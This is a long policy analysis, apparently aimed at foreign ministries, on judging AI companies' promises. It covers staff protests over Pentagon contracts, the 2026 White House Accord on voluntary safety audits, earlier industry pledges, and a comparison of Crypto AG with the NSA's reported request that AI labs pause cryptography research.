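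Google's contract lets the Pentagon use the company's models on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. It states that the system "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but legal experts cited in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) said this wording does not bind the Pentagon. One of them, Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI, said Google must adjust its safety filters if the government asks. Staff pressure seems to have achieved more at OpenAI, where the backlash helped lead the company to add a clause in March on surveillance of Americans.

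Few people resigned. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led robotics at OpenAI, left in March. At Google, Turner and René Mayrhofer, a director of Android security, left over the contract, and two more DeepMind researchers, Andreas Kirsch and Sofia Liguori, followed in October. Dean left in August. Turner credited him with honoring his 2018 pledge but noted that no public information linked his departure to the contract. Google DeepMind had other troubles that summer, and Nolan (2026), in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, reported that several other prominent researchers were also leaving.

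| | Göttingen, 1957 | Maven, 2018 | Google and OpenAI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who took part | 18 leading physicists | About 4,000 signatories | Nearly 900 signatories by March 10, then more than 600 on Google's April letter |
| Known resignations | None | About a dozen | At least five |
| What they asked for | No German nuclear weapons | An end to Google's military AI work | No domestic mass surveillance or autonomous killing, later no classified work at all |
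| What followed | The government said it had no plans for a German bomb | Google left Maven and pledged not to build weapons | Both companies signed for all lawful uses |
| What the state got | American weapons under American control | The same work from other companies | Models from eight companies |

### Why the leverage has shrunk

Google was the only prominent company to leave Maven in 2018, and its competitors were eager for military work. That November, Axios' *Big tech and startups are hungry for defense contracts* (2018) suggested that Google's hesitation might be an anomaly. By 2026 an effective refusal would have had to include almost every leading laboratory. The Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies on May 1, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026). Turner concedes that Elon Musk's xAI would have supplied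 the Pentagon even if Google had refused.

Google has also become a harder place to organize. A former employee who resigned over Maven told Fortune that the company later shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, and that layoffs had weakened the staff's bargaining position. Former employees may not be free to speak. Liguori told the BBC that she was in principle barred from criticizing Google for the rest of her life. She spoke anyway, and *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) reports that her case helped force a reversal of the gag on former staff.

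Automation may matter more than any of this. AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories, and CSIS notes that many technology companies say AI agents do most of their software work while engineers oversee them. If employees who do a tenth of the human work refuse, a laboratory where people do all the research slows by about 10 percent. If AI systems do four-fifths of the research, the loss is about 2 percent, and the systems may be able to make up even that.

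This calculation assumes that the AI can do the missing people's work. If the remaining human work consists of judgments that no model can yet make, the few people who make them gain leverage, and a refusal by five of them could stop a project that a petition of 900 would not delay. For a while, automation probably shifts power from ordinary engineers to a small group at the top, the group that a company can most easily win over with money. Once the systems can replace that group too, its members lose their leverage.

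The mechanism is weaker still in China. The Center for Public Integrity reported in 2018 that Pentagon officials saw this as a basic difference between the two countries, because Beijing can conscript experts for military work while Washington has to attract them. In early 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs, as guidance rather than an outright ban, to avoid traveling to the United States. Officials feared that travelers might reveal secrets, or that the United States might detain them as bargaining chips, as China believed had happened to Huawei's Meng Wanzhou. The Information reported soon afterwards that DeepSeek had restricted some employees' foreign travel and that its parent company held some of their passports. Researchers who cannot leave the country can still resign, but they cannot easily take what they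 know to a foreign competitor.

In 2019, thousands of Chinese programmers backed an online campaign against twelve-hour working days, and several Chinese browsers blocked the page. There is no public record of a comparable letter against military work from a Chinese laboratory's staff, but that is almost no evidence of what they think.

### The democratic objection

The America First Policy Institute objected to Anthropic that accountable officials should decide the terms of war. That objection also covers Google's engineers, whom nobody elected. Altman made a similar point about companies in March, when he called it "bad for society" for them to abandon democratic norms because they dislike who is in power. The objection applies more strongly to employees, who do not answer even to shareholders. Another group of researchers could use the same power for ends the 2026 signatories would hate,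 such as stopping a government from regulating their industry.

Supporters usually reply that refusing a job is not a veto. The signatories asked their own employers to decline certain work, and the Pentagon could hire someone else, and did. Turner's proposed contract terms would have allowed uses such as missile defense. Supporters can add that Congress never voted to let the military use AI for mass surveillance of Americans, so the refusal delayed an official's demand rather than a decision by Congress.

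The reply is persuasive about 2018 and 2026, but only because the refusals failed to stop the Pentagon. "We Will Not Be Divided" sought a united refusal by every leading laboratory, which would have given the staff something close to a veto. Even then, Congress could respond by drafting researchers, paying for a government laboratory or writing the disputed limits into law. Each would require a public vote, which is more democratic scrutiny than the Pentagon's contracts received. That seems enough to defend a refusal to build a particular thing, but it would not justify secretly sabotaging work that staff had agreed to do.

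Whether the refusals work matters more to a foreign government than whether they are legitimate. But the government should be careful about praising them, since American officials already inclined to call the protesters unpatriotic would use the praise against them. Foreign media follow these departures closely. *我为自己的工作感到羞耻* ("I feel ashamed of my work"; 王, 2026) retold the BBC's report on Liguori and Kirsch for Chinese readers within a day.

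### What a foreign government can learn from staff

A ministry should give more weight to employees' actions that involve greater personal sacrifice. Signing a letter anonymously carries almost no risk, but signing with a name and job title puts a career at risk. The signatures of the 20 or more directors and vice presidents on Google's April letter are therefore more informative than those of several hundred unnamed colleagues. Resignation is the greatest sacrifice, particularly for someone who has no other job to go to. Turner turned down approaches from other laboratories and was unemployed when he published his account. Liguori gave up her post and defied a contract to explain why. Dean's departure is harder to interpret despite his importance, because a famous researcher at a struggling laboratory has many reasons to leave.

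In the spring of 2026, Google's staff were also a better guide to the company than its managers. Turner expected the company to give in while senior people assured him it would not. After the signing, Demis Hassabis, then DeepMind's chief executive, told staff that the company's AI principles had not changed, although he had co-written the 2025 post that removed the ban on weapons. This is one case, told by a participant who turned out to be right, and disappointed employees elsewhere may predict betrayals that never happen. Still, employees have far less reason than a press office to flatter foreign customers.

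Staff can reveal demands and contracts that neither the company nor the state has announced. Google had hidden its part in Maven behind a contractor, and most employees learned of its 2026 agreement through the press. But staff cannot see how the Pentagon uses a model on a classified network, and Kirsch told the BBC that Google itself seemed to know little about this. Watching the staff therefore helps a ministry estimate W and, to a lesser extent, D, but gives it almost no information about S, the chance that the state quietly ignores a limit.

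"We Will Not Be Divided" objected to *domestic* mass surveillance, as did the petition to Dean. Turner later regretted having asked for protection only for Americans, and his model contract terms went further. A French or Indian official could not have inferred from nearly 900 signatures that anyone at Google would resign over the surveillance of Paris or Delhi.

Britain has an advantage over other foreign governments because DeepMind has its headquarters in London and its staff there work under British law. In May 2026 those staff asked Google to recognize two unions, which would represent around 1,000 people (Nolan, 2026, *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*). They wanted the old weapons pledge back, an independent ethics body, and an individual right to refuse work on moral grounds, and they planned "research strikes" in which staff would stop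 working on products such as Gemini. British law protects strikes that mainly concern matters like pay, duties and conditions, so a strike purely against a Pentagon contract might not qualify. A personal right to refuse fits the law more easily because it is a condition of employment. Parliament could make that right law, and Washington could not repeal it, but it would cover only staff in Britain, and Google could move the work to California.

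## The White House Accord and pledges made alongside a government

The employees who wrote to Google and OpenAI in 2026 opposed what their own government wanted. On September 29 of that year, six AI companies signed a set of promises, and President Trump signed with them. A pledge like this is hard to interpret from abroad because its wording may come from the companies, the state or both, and the state itself has still promised nothing.

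### What the six companies signed

The one-page document is titled White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is the administration's new name for AI. Dario Amodei signed for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Jensen Huang for Nvidia and Elon Musk for xAI, now part of SpaceX, as Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). They agreed to four layers of oversight. Each company would set up "robust internal controls", have its own staff check them, hire an independent auditor to judge whether they work, and have a board committee review the findings. Some companies were already doing parts of this or had promised to.

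Trump's signature committed the government to very little. The closest the text comes to giving the state a duty is a line that "it may make sense" over time to codify the steps into law. Earlier that day, Trump had said he would never stifle the technology's growth. The vice president spoke of working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*).

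The Accord contains no penalties and at first had no dates, as Stan (2026) noted in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*. Trump called it "morally binding". He told reporters that the companies would be "policing each other", according to Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*. However, rivals cannot inspect one another's controls and would mostly learn of a lapse from the press. The US Federal Trade Commission can pursue companies that deceive their customers, so a company would run some legal risk by advertising an auditor it had never hired, but almost none by openly dropping the promise. Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) concludes that the Accord needs binding enforcement or federal oversight.

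The deadlines came on December 3, after the companies met the administration's AI task force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force, and one of its vice chairs is Emil Michael, who had negotiated for the Pentagon against Anthropic. By December 31, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to set minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim" to hold a meeting of an independent board committee that reviews compliance. The commitments remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

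A company can meet every December deadline by appointing someone, signing a contract and publishing a blog post. The January standards matter more, but each company writes its own, so a ministry abroad will be able to confirm that they exist well before it can tell whether they are strict.

### How earlier pledges fared

One of the Accord's two well-known predecessors dates from July 2023, when seven American companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight commitments at the Biden White House. They agreed, among other things, to test models before release and to protect model weights from theft. Nine more companies joined later. The signatories intended the commitments to last until regulation covered substantially the same issues.

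Wang and colleagues found an average score of 53 percent for these commitments, but scores varied widely by subject. On protecting model weights, the average was 17 percent, and eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero. Part of that gap reflects secrecy, since companies have good reasons not to disclose their security measures. Even so, foreign governments had the least evidence about the promise that probably mattered most to their own security.

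The second set of pledges came from a summit in Seoul that the British and South Korean governments hosted in May 2024. Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments there, and four joined afterwards. The signatories came from the United States, Canada, France, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and China. They promised to publish safety frameworks that set the thresholds at which they would consider risks intolerable, and to do so before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They also promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

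METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with published frameworks in 2025. All were among the twenty signatories, and none was Chinese. Musk's xAI met the Paris deadline only with a draft, promised a final version within three months and took about six. In August 2025, sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro without timely safety information. Twelve out of twenty is a fair result for a promise with no penalty for breaking it. Companies probably kept the promise to publish better than the one about model weights because it had a date and anyone could check it. No signatory has visibly given up a model because of the promise to stop development, so there is no record by which to judge that promise.

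These results suggest that the companies will probably meet the Accord's December deadlines, but that meeting them will be weak evidence of how the companies would behave if an audit went badly. *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers*, a 2026 publication by the Federation of American Scientists, warns that treating such arrangements as permanent could produce a decade of voluntary commitments with no enforceable accountability.

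In the formula from the first section, D, the chance that the home state demands a breach, is low for pledges that state likes, because Washington has no obvious reason to forbid a safety audit it has just celebrated. With D at 0.05 and R at 0.2, a company that is 95 percent likely to mean its promise has a 91 percent chance of keeping it, and one that is 50 percent likely to mean it has a 48 percent chance. The outcome therefore depends almost entirely on sincerity, which mattered least in the earlier examples. But D stays low only while the government's approval lasts. President Biden followed the 2023 commitments with an executive order that October, and Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. A few weeks later Anthropic removed the commitments from a page on its website. After a watchdog group noticed, the company said it still stood by them.

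### Why a state might let companies do the promising

A government that wants a rival to believe it will handle dangerous AI models carefully, but does not want to sign anything, can send a proxy signal by encouraging its companies to promise care in public. If the rival reciprocates, the government can take the matter up officially. If the rival ignores or exploits the gesture, the government can describe the promises as a private business decision. It does not need its legislature's approval, and a court or treaty partner can't hold it to what the companies promised.

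China's part in the Seoul summit is a possible example of a company pledging on its government's behalf. Chinese officials took part in the ministers' session, but China did not sign the ministers' statement. Zhipu, a Beijing company with state investors, signed the company commitments, including a promise to halt a model whose risks it could not control. Beijing may have approved this as an easy way to show goodwill. Zhipu may equally have wanted foreign customers or a place beside OpenAI and Google. The public record doesn't settle which. When Zhipu published no framework before Paris, no one could accuse the Chinese government of breaking a promise.

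The United States has a similar motive. In February 2026 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, set out an American "rejection of global governance" of AI at a summit in India, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). An administration that refuses international duties on principle might still want others to see its companies behaving responsibly. Kratsios also attended the December meeting that set the Accord's deadlines.

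### When governments believe deniable signals

Political scientists have mostly studied deniable signals between states in crises, so their findings apply to AI companies only by analogy. The analogy is still useful because it distinguishes secrecy from deniability, which people tend to confuse.

Keren Yarhi-Milo, a political scientist at Columbia University, argued in a 2013 article, *Tying Hands Behind Closed Doors*, that a leader's secret assurance to an adversary can be binding if its exposure would damage the leader. This helps explain why leaders reassure adversaries in secret when a public promise would seem to bind them more. In 1971 and 1972, President Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger privately gave Beijing assurances about Taiwan that many of Nixon's own supporters would have resented. The secrecy made these assurances more believable because Beijing could hurt Nixon by revealing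 them.

Unlike a private assurance, a company's public pledge gives a foreign government no hold over the company's home state, because everyone already knows about it. The state also loses nothing when someone asks whether it agrees with the pledge. A private assurance from an American official to a British one may therefore be worth more than a public ceremony with six chief executives, provided the official would be embarrassed if the assurance became public.

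In 2019, Azusa Katagiri and Eric Min tested the value of private messages on a larger scale, using more than 18,000 declassified documents from the Berlin crisis of 1958 to 1963 to see what changed the White House's estimate of Soviet resolve. Actions, such as troop movements, had the most influence. Private statements had more influence than public ones, which were noisier because Soviet leaders were addressing several audiences at once. The Accord also addresses several audiences. It came five weeks before the midterm elections and was meant to calm Americans, many of whom fear AI and oppose data centers in their towns. Foreign readers have to account for these domestic aims before they can identify any message meant for them.

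A deniable act can still send a clear signal. During the Korean War, Soviet pilots secretly flew against American aircraft. Austin Carson's 2018 book *Secret Wars* describes how American officials knew this and kept quiet, because admitting it would have created pressure to widen the war. Rory Cormac and Richard Aldrich, writing the same year on "implausible deniability", argued that covert operations are seldom truly secret, and that states keep using them partly because an open secret leaves everyone room to avoid a confrontation. In both accounts, the other side believed the signal because the sender had committed aircraft or money, or had risked war. A government that lets a company publish a pledge has committed and risked nothing comparable.

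### Telling who is speaking

A foreign government can look for four signs, none of which is decisive. The first can be impossible to observe, as with the joint statement on cryptography that Anthropic and OpenAI issued in December 2026 after dealings with American security agencies.

| Sign | A company speaking for itself | A company repeating its government | A government speaking through a company |
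|---|---|---|---|
| Who drafted the text | The company | The company, in officials' language, or the officials themselves | Officials wrote or cleared it and kept their names off it |
| Whether officials repeat it | They ignore it or attack it | They praise it at home as their own success | They raise it with foreign counterparts |
| Whether policy follows | Policy goes its own way | The policy existed first | Policy moves in the same direction if the response is good |
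| What the state pays if the promise fails | Nothing | Some embarrassment | The trust of whoever was meant to receive the message |

Anthropic was speaking for itself when it refused the Pentagon's terms, since the president attacked it for doing so. In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed safety commitments organized by an industry alliance with ties to China's industry ministry. Those pledges belong in one of the other two categories, but outsiders can't easily tell which.

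The Accord is harder to sort because the industry it covers produced the first draft and officials helped shape the text. Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge*, reported that the idea began with Zuckerberg, the Meta chief executive. He discussed it with House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner for the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, the week before the signing, and then circulated a draft. Politico's sources agreed that Zuckerberg was the chief architect, and two of them said that Huang and administration officials had also helped shape the text.

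Officials eagerly repeated the message, but to an American audience. Trump compared the Accord to "a constitution", and David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, credited the president's leadership for the companies' acceptance of responsibility, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). Trump's remarks on the day of the signing are evidence against reading the Accord as a message to Beijing, despite the dinner for Xi and the two countries' agreement during that visit to set up a channel for handling AI incidents. Asked about working with China, Trump said he hadn't wanted to do anything because the United States was leading. A government using its companies to hint at mutual restraint would be unlikely to tell reporters that it saw no reason for any.

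Some policy has followed. Gold (2026) reports in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that the task force adopted its charter on October 15, starting a 120-day period for advising on how the government should handle AI, and commissioned a report on risks to cybersecurity, biosecurity and control of the models. The task force set dates for the pledges at its December meeting. The administration has been less open about the rules that affect foreigners most. Three weeks before the signing, ARI (2026), a group that campaigns for AI regulation, and other advocates were still asking Trump to publish the framework under which the government gets early access to new models.

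The state would lose almost nothing if the promises failed, because Congress has passed no law that would lapse and no ally has given anything in return. Trump would be somewhat embarrassed, though he could blame the companies.

Satya Nadella and Jeff Bezos both attended the lunch at which the others agreed to the Accord, but neither Microsoft nor Amazon signed. Both companies sell heavily to the government, so an administration that wanted to send a message through its AI industry could have pressured them to sign. As far as the public record shows, neither was penalized for not signing. In February, by contrast, the same administration had tried to drive Anthropic out of the defense market for declining a contract term.

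The signs suggest a case that the table does not cover, in which an industry speaks through its government. The companies offered to regulate themselves, and the White House adopted the offer as its policy. If this reading is right, the Accord is fairly good evidence that the administration does not intend to impose binding safety rules soon, which a British or Indian regulator would want to know. It is poor evidence that Washington will restrain its own use of AI or protect foreign customers, since the reported terms cover neither.

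### What a weak signal is good for

Being able to deny a proxy signal makes it attractive to the sender but less credible to the receiver, because a message that a government can disown without consequence is cheap talk. Suppose a foreign ministry thinks there is a 30 percent chance that another state intends to be careful with AI. A careful state would endorse a company pledge nine times in ten, and a careless one seven times in ten, because the gesture looks good and commits the state to nothing. After seeing the pledge, the ministry should raise its estimate to about 36 percent. If the state had instead passed a law binding itself, which a careful state might do half the time and a careless one only one time in twenty, the estimate would rise to 81 percent. These figures are invented, but the gap between the two results would remain under most reasonable changes to them.

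Defenders of proxy signals answer that the signals are meant to start a conversation, which takes much less trust than an agreement. China's approach to the United States in the early 1970s shows how such signals can fail and how they can work. In October 1970 Mao Zedong had the American journalist Edgar Snow stand beside him at the National Day parade in Beijing to hint that he was open to better relations. Kissinger later admitted that the hint was too subtle and that Washington had missed it. The following April China invited the American table tennis team to visit. Beijing could have dismissed the trip as sport if the Americans had responded badly. Nixon responded well, and within three months Kissinger was in Beijing. The two governments were also exchanging messages through Pakistan, so the visit was not the only cause, but it let each side see how the other's public would react.

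AI companies have already played a similar role. The Financial Times reported in January 2024 that staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere had met experts from Chinese state-backed institutions in Geneva twice during 2023, with the knowledge of American and Chinese officials. The two governments held their first official talks on AI there in May 2024. Biden and Xi had agreed to those talks the previous November, so the company meetings may have contributed little beyond a shared vocabulary.

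The reply is correct but incomplete. A meeting takes little effort, and a ministry that thinks a useful agreement would be worth ten times the effort of seeking one should go ahead even if it sees only a 15 percent chance of success. It would therefore make the same decision at 30 percent as at 36. The proxy signal gives both sides a subject they can bear to discuss and a person to call. The danger is in treating it as more than that, for instance by postponing a request for legal guarantees because American companies have hired auditors. Washington and Beijing also have their incident channel now, so the Accord can add little to communication between them.

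Allies are in a better position to use the Accord. None of the five dated commitments gives a foreign government access to the auditors' findings. Britain could ask the White House, rather than the companies, to let its AI Security Institute read them. Washington would lose some control over sensitive information by agreeing and some goodwill by refusing, so London would learn more from either answer than from the Accord.

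## Crypto AG, the NSA's 2026 request and arrangements outsiders cannot see

The White House Accord and its signatories were public, but foreign governments have also depended on companies whose most important arrangement was secret. For decades Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines secretly owned by American and West German intelligence, sold weakened equipment to much of the world.

### How the CIA came to own Crypto AG

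Boris Hagelin, a Swedish businessman, made his fortune from a portable cipher machine that American soldiers carried in the Second World War. In 1951 he made an unwritten agreement with William Friedman, the leading American codebreaker, to sell his best machines only to countries Washington approved. A paid agreement followed in 1960. By then Hagelin's company, Crypto AG, was in Switzerland, whose neutrality reassured customers that distrusted both Washington and Moscow.

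In June 1970, as Hagelin neared retirement, the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, bought the company for about $5.75 million. A law firm in Liechtenstein hid the owners' names. Only one member of the new board knew who the owners were, according to the CIA's internal history, which The Washington Post, the German broadcaster ZDF and the Swiss broadcaster SRF obtained and reported on in February 2020. The BND sold its share in the early 1990s, and the CIA kept the company until 2018.

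More than 120 countries bought Crypto AG's equipment, including Iran, Argentina, India, Pakistan, the Vatican, and NATO members such as Italy and Turkey. The West Germans were surprised at how readily the Americans spied on their allies. In the 1980s, Crypto AG's machines accounted for roughly 40 percent of the foreign government messages that the NSA decoded. The Soviet Union and China were never customers.

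### How the machines were weak

A cipher machine of this kind generates a long stream of characters that looks random and combines it with the message, letter by letter. The recipient's machine, set to the same key, generates the same stream and removes it. Secrecy depends on nobody else being able to predict the stream. If the stream repeats, an eavesdropper can take two passages that used the same stretch and subtract one from the other, which cancels the stream and leaves a mixture of two ordinary texts to work on.

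The NSA helped to design streams that looked endless but contained repetitions or patterns its computers could exploit. This flaw could cut a codebreaking job from months to seconds. It was in the mathematics, and the machines didn't transmit their keys or contain a secret switch that an inspector could find. Friendly countries received sound versions of the same products.

### Suspicions that came to nothing

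After the 1982 Falklands War, Argentina suspected that its Crypto AG equipment had let Britain read its messages. The company sent Kjell-Ove Widman, a Swedish mathematician who was one of the few insiders, to Buenos Aires. Widman blamed an outdated voice scrambler and told the Argentines that their main cipher machines were unbreakable, and they kept buying them.

In March 1992 Iran arrested Hans Bühler, a Crypto AG salesman, and interrogators questioned him for nine months about the company's links to Western intelligence, of which he knew nothing. The BND secretly paid about $1 million for his release, the company dismissed him, and he took his suspicions to the Swiss press. In 1995 The Baltimore Sun published evidence that an NSA cryptographer had attended a design meeting for the company's machines in 1975. Several countries suspended or cancelled their contracts. According to the CIA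 history, Iran resumed buying almost at once.

These buyers had reasons to stay with Crypto AG. They weighed hints and press reports against equipment that worked, a neutral country's reputation and technicians they had known for years. Swiss federal police had looked into the allegations in the 1990s and found no proof. Changing suppliers would also have meant retraining staff at every embassy to use a machine that might have been no safer.

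Engineers who studied the machines got closer to the truth than anyone who questioned the people selling them. In 1977 the NSA complained that it could no longer read Syria's diplomatic traffic. Peter Frutiger, a Crypto AG engineer, had apparently fixed the weakness in the Syrians' machines on his trips to Damascus, and the chief executive fired him. The next year the company hired Mengia Caflisch, an electrical engineer whom the NSA considered too bright to be kept unaware. She and her colleagues found that they could break some of the company's products, and managers restricted what they could work on.

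### The Swiss inquiry and the people who did not know

In November 2020, the Swiss parliamentary delegation that oversees the intelligence services reported that the Swiss foreign intelligence service had known since 1993 that foreign agencies were behind Crypto AG, and had later used its own knowledge of the weaknesses in the company's devices. The service had not told the cabinet, which learned of the matter only in late 2019. Swiss ministers who vouched for the country's neutral industry in those years could therefore have done so in good faith.

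Most of Crypto AG's staff believed the machines were secure and told customers so. Bühler's nine months of questioning show how little a customer could learn by testing their honesty. A salesman who wouldn't know about a flaw gives the same assurance whether or not one exists, so the assurance is no evidence either way.

W therefore has to measure the sincerity of whoever decides what the company makes. At Crypto AG, the sales force's W was close to 1 and the owners' was zero. Buyers had also examined the wrong state. Swiss law and Swiss officials had less control over the company than Washington and Bonn did, and studying Swiss politics would not have revealed this.

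### What the AI companies told the NSA

In the summer of 2026, at least three American AI companies told the NSA and the Commerce Department's AI testing center that they were making much faster progress than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) identifies them as Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google. The companies had not broken encryption, but they thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China might steal the work.

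Some of this research was public. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature method, and a new attack on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither attack affected any system in use, and the findings that did went privately to the US government.

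Outsiders learned of the pause in stages. On November 30, The Information's *OpenAI Tells Researchers to Steer Clear of Cryptography-Breaking Math* reported that Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, had told staff to stop using the company's AI on problems whose solution might break cryptography. A reader could have taken that for the company's own caution. Three days later, The New York Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had paused at the NSA's request. On December 6, Reuters added Google to the list, in a story Geo News carried as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026).

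| Company | What anonymous sources told reporters | What the company has said |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | On hold since October | Joint statement that mentions no pause |
| OpenAI | Paused at the NSA's request | The same statement, and Altman's remark that the government should decide on such work |
| Google | Nearly at a standstill since November | No response to Reuters |

Reuters' two sources said that all three companies had paused, but VandeHei wrote that it was unclear whether all of them had. "Pause" may also mean different things, since a company could stop searching for new attacks and still test what a model can do before releasing it.

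### The joint statement

On December 2 the NSA (2026) advised everyone who runs or supplies American national security systems to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. *Tech companies back U.S. call to upgrade encryption systems* (PBS News, 2026) reported the agency's statement that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography now in use. Eight technology companies endorsed the call. But neither the government nor the companies named the affected standards, and speculation grew online that the encryption protecting banks was about to fail, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (Johnson, 2026).

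On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI tried to calm things down with a joint statement, published by Anthropic (2026). They confirmed that their researchers had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models, but said these posed no immediate threat and did not affect the new post-quantum standards. The companies had promptly reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when". They were withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries, and adding safeguards to keep their models from helping to develop new attacks.

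The two companies did not mention a pause or a request for one. They wrote, in the present tense, that they test their models' cryptographic abilities because finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act. They also argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. If Reuters' sources are right, much of this research had already stopped when the companies wrote this. The passage may still be accurate about testing, and it can also be read as a protest the companies were not free to make openly. A foreign reader cannot tell which reading is right.

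*The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that the White House reposted the statement with one by Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who said the companies had committed in the Accord to acting responsibly. For a few hours the companies and the government were saying almost the same thing, and neither mentioned what the government had asked the companies to do.

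### Unreleased models and the rules under discussion

VandeHei also reported that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and sometimes delays them, and that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models". He compared this to a secret regulatory regime and could not say why officials keep it quiet. He named no models, and the report rests on his sources alone. If it is correct, the reviews can stop a release and so work much like the licensing that Trump's June order rejected, even though the order made early reviews voluntary.

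Foreign customers would have trouble noticing such an arrangement. A company that delays a model or withdraws a feature can cite its own safety tests, and often those will be the only reason. In September, British officials could not tell why they had not received Mythos 5.1, and an arrangement of this kind is now another possible explanation for any delay.

The NSA is considering stricter rules and has sent proposals to the companies, according to Reuters. People in the AI industry would need American security clearances for sensitive cryptographic work, the NSA would see any significant codebreaking result first, and commercial users would find it harder to use AI to search for weaknesses. Reuters could not determine whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them.

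The critics' most practical objection is that the rules would bind only Americans. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, told Reuters that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." One source said the pause had already set Anthropic back nearly two months, while by some estimates Chinese models are only 90 days behind. Another said some foreign cryptographers might have their own work classified and lose the right to read it.

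Clearances would also make arrangements like this one harder to discover. Almost everything outsiders know about the pause comes from people who spoke to reporters anonymously. Once the government classifies a subject, an employee who talks about it risks going to prison as well as losing their job. Few would resign and explain why, as the Google researchers did in 2026.

### Why states prefer to ask

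An informal request lets a government act within days and without a statute. A company can contest a Section 702 order before the surveillance court, but an informal request gives it nothing to appeal, and a later government can deny that anyone was compelled. Refusal is lawful, but a company deciding whether to refuse will remember how the Pentagon treated Anthropic.

Arrangements that begin with such requests can last for decades. In 1945 the US Army asked the three main international telegraph companies for copies of the telegrams they carried to and from the United States. The companies worried about breaking the law, but agreed after receiving informal assurances that they would not be prosecuted. The NSA inherited the program, known as SHAMROCK, and by its last years was selecting about 150,000 messages a month for analysts to read. The program ended in 1975, as Senate investigators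 were getting close to uncovering it. In those thirty years, the companies never told their customers, who included foreign embassies in Washington, about the copies.

The NSA's wish to see results first also has a gentler precedent. In 1981, after the agency's director warned that academic research on ciphers could damage national security, a panel of the American Council on Education proposed that researchers voluntarily send the NSA their papers before publication. Some did, and the agency asked for few changes. The scheme was public, so a foreign reader of an American paper on ciphers could know that the NSA might have seen it first.

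### How alike the two cases are

Crypto AG's owners sold governments a product they had deliberately broken and used it to spy on the buyers. As far as anyone knows, the AI companies have not sold anyone a weakened cipher. They found flaws that had always existed in mathematics chosen by others, reported them, and stopped looking for more when officials asked. Security researchers normally restrict knowledge of unfixed flaws. Altman said openly on a podcast that encryption is a special case in which the government is right to decide who sees what.

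The NSA's public warning is also hard to reconcile with a plan to repeat Crypto AG by quietly exploiting the flaws. The agency gets some of its intelligence by breaking other countries' weak encryption, and the warning prompts everyone, including adversaries, to replace that encryption. VandeHei reported that the warning came sooner than the companies expected.

Still, the agency that received the findings both protects American networks and breaks into foreign ones. Months passed between the first private conversations and the warning. A central bank in Brazil or a ministry in Jakarta that used the affected cryptography also needed time to protect itself, and by early December it still did not know which of its systems were at risk. Nothing on the public record suggests that the NSA has used the discoveries to read foreign messages. But foreign customers were not consulted on what to disclose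 and when, and they could not tell from the companies' public promise of responsible conduct that another government was being consulted.

### What hidden arrangements do to a ministry's estimates

A ministry that estimates D from the demands it can see will underestimate it. Suppose D is really 0.4 but only one demand in four becomes public, so the ministry estimates 0.1. If W is 0.95 and R is 0.2, the ministry will put the chance that the pledge holds at 0.87, when it is actually 0.65. It can make this mistake even if it judges the company's sincerity correctly.

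A company's silence is only weak evidence that it has no hidden arrangement with its government. Suppose a ministry thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a supplier has such an arrangement. A supplier without one has nothing to reveal, and a supplier with one would keep quiet perhaps 95 times in 100. After hearing nothing, the ministry should lower its estimate only to about 19 percent.

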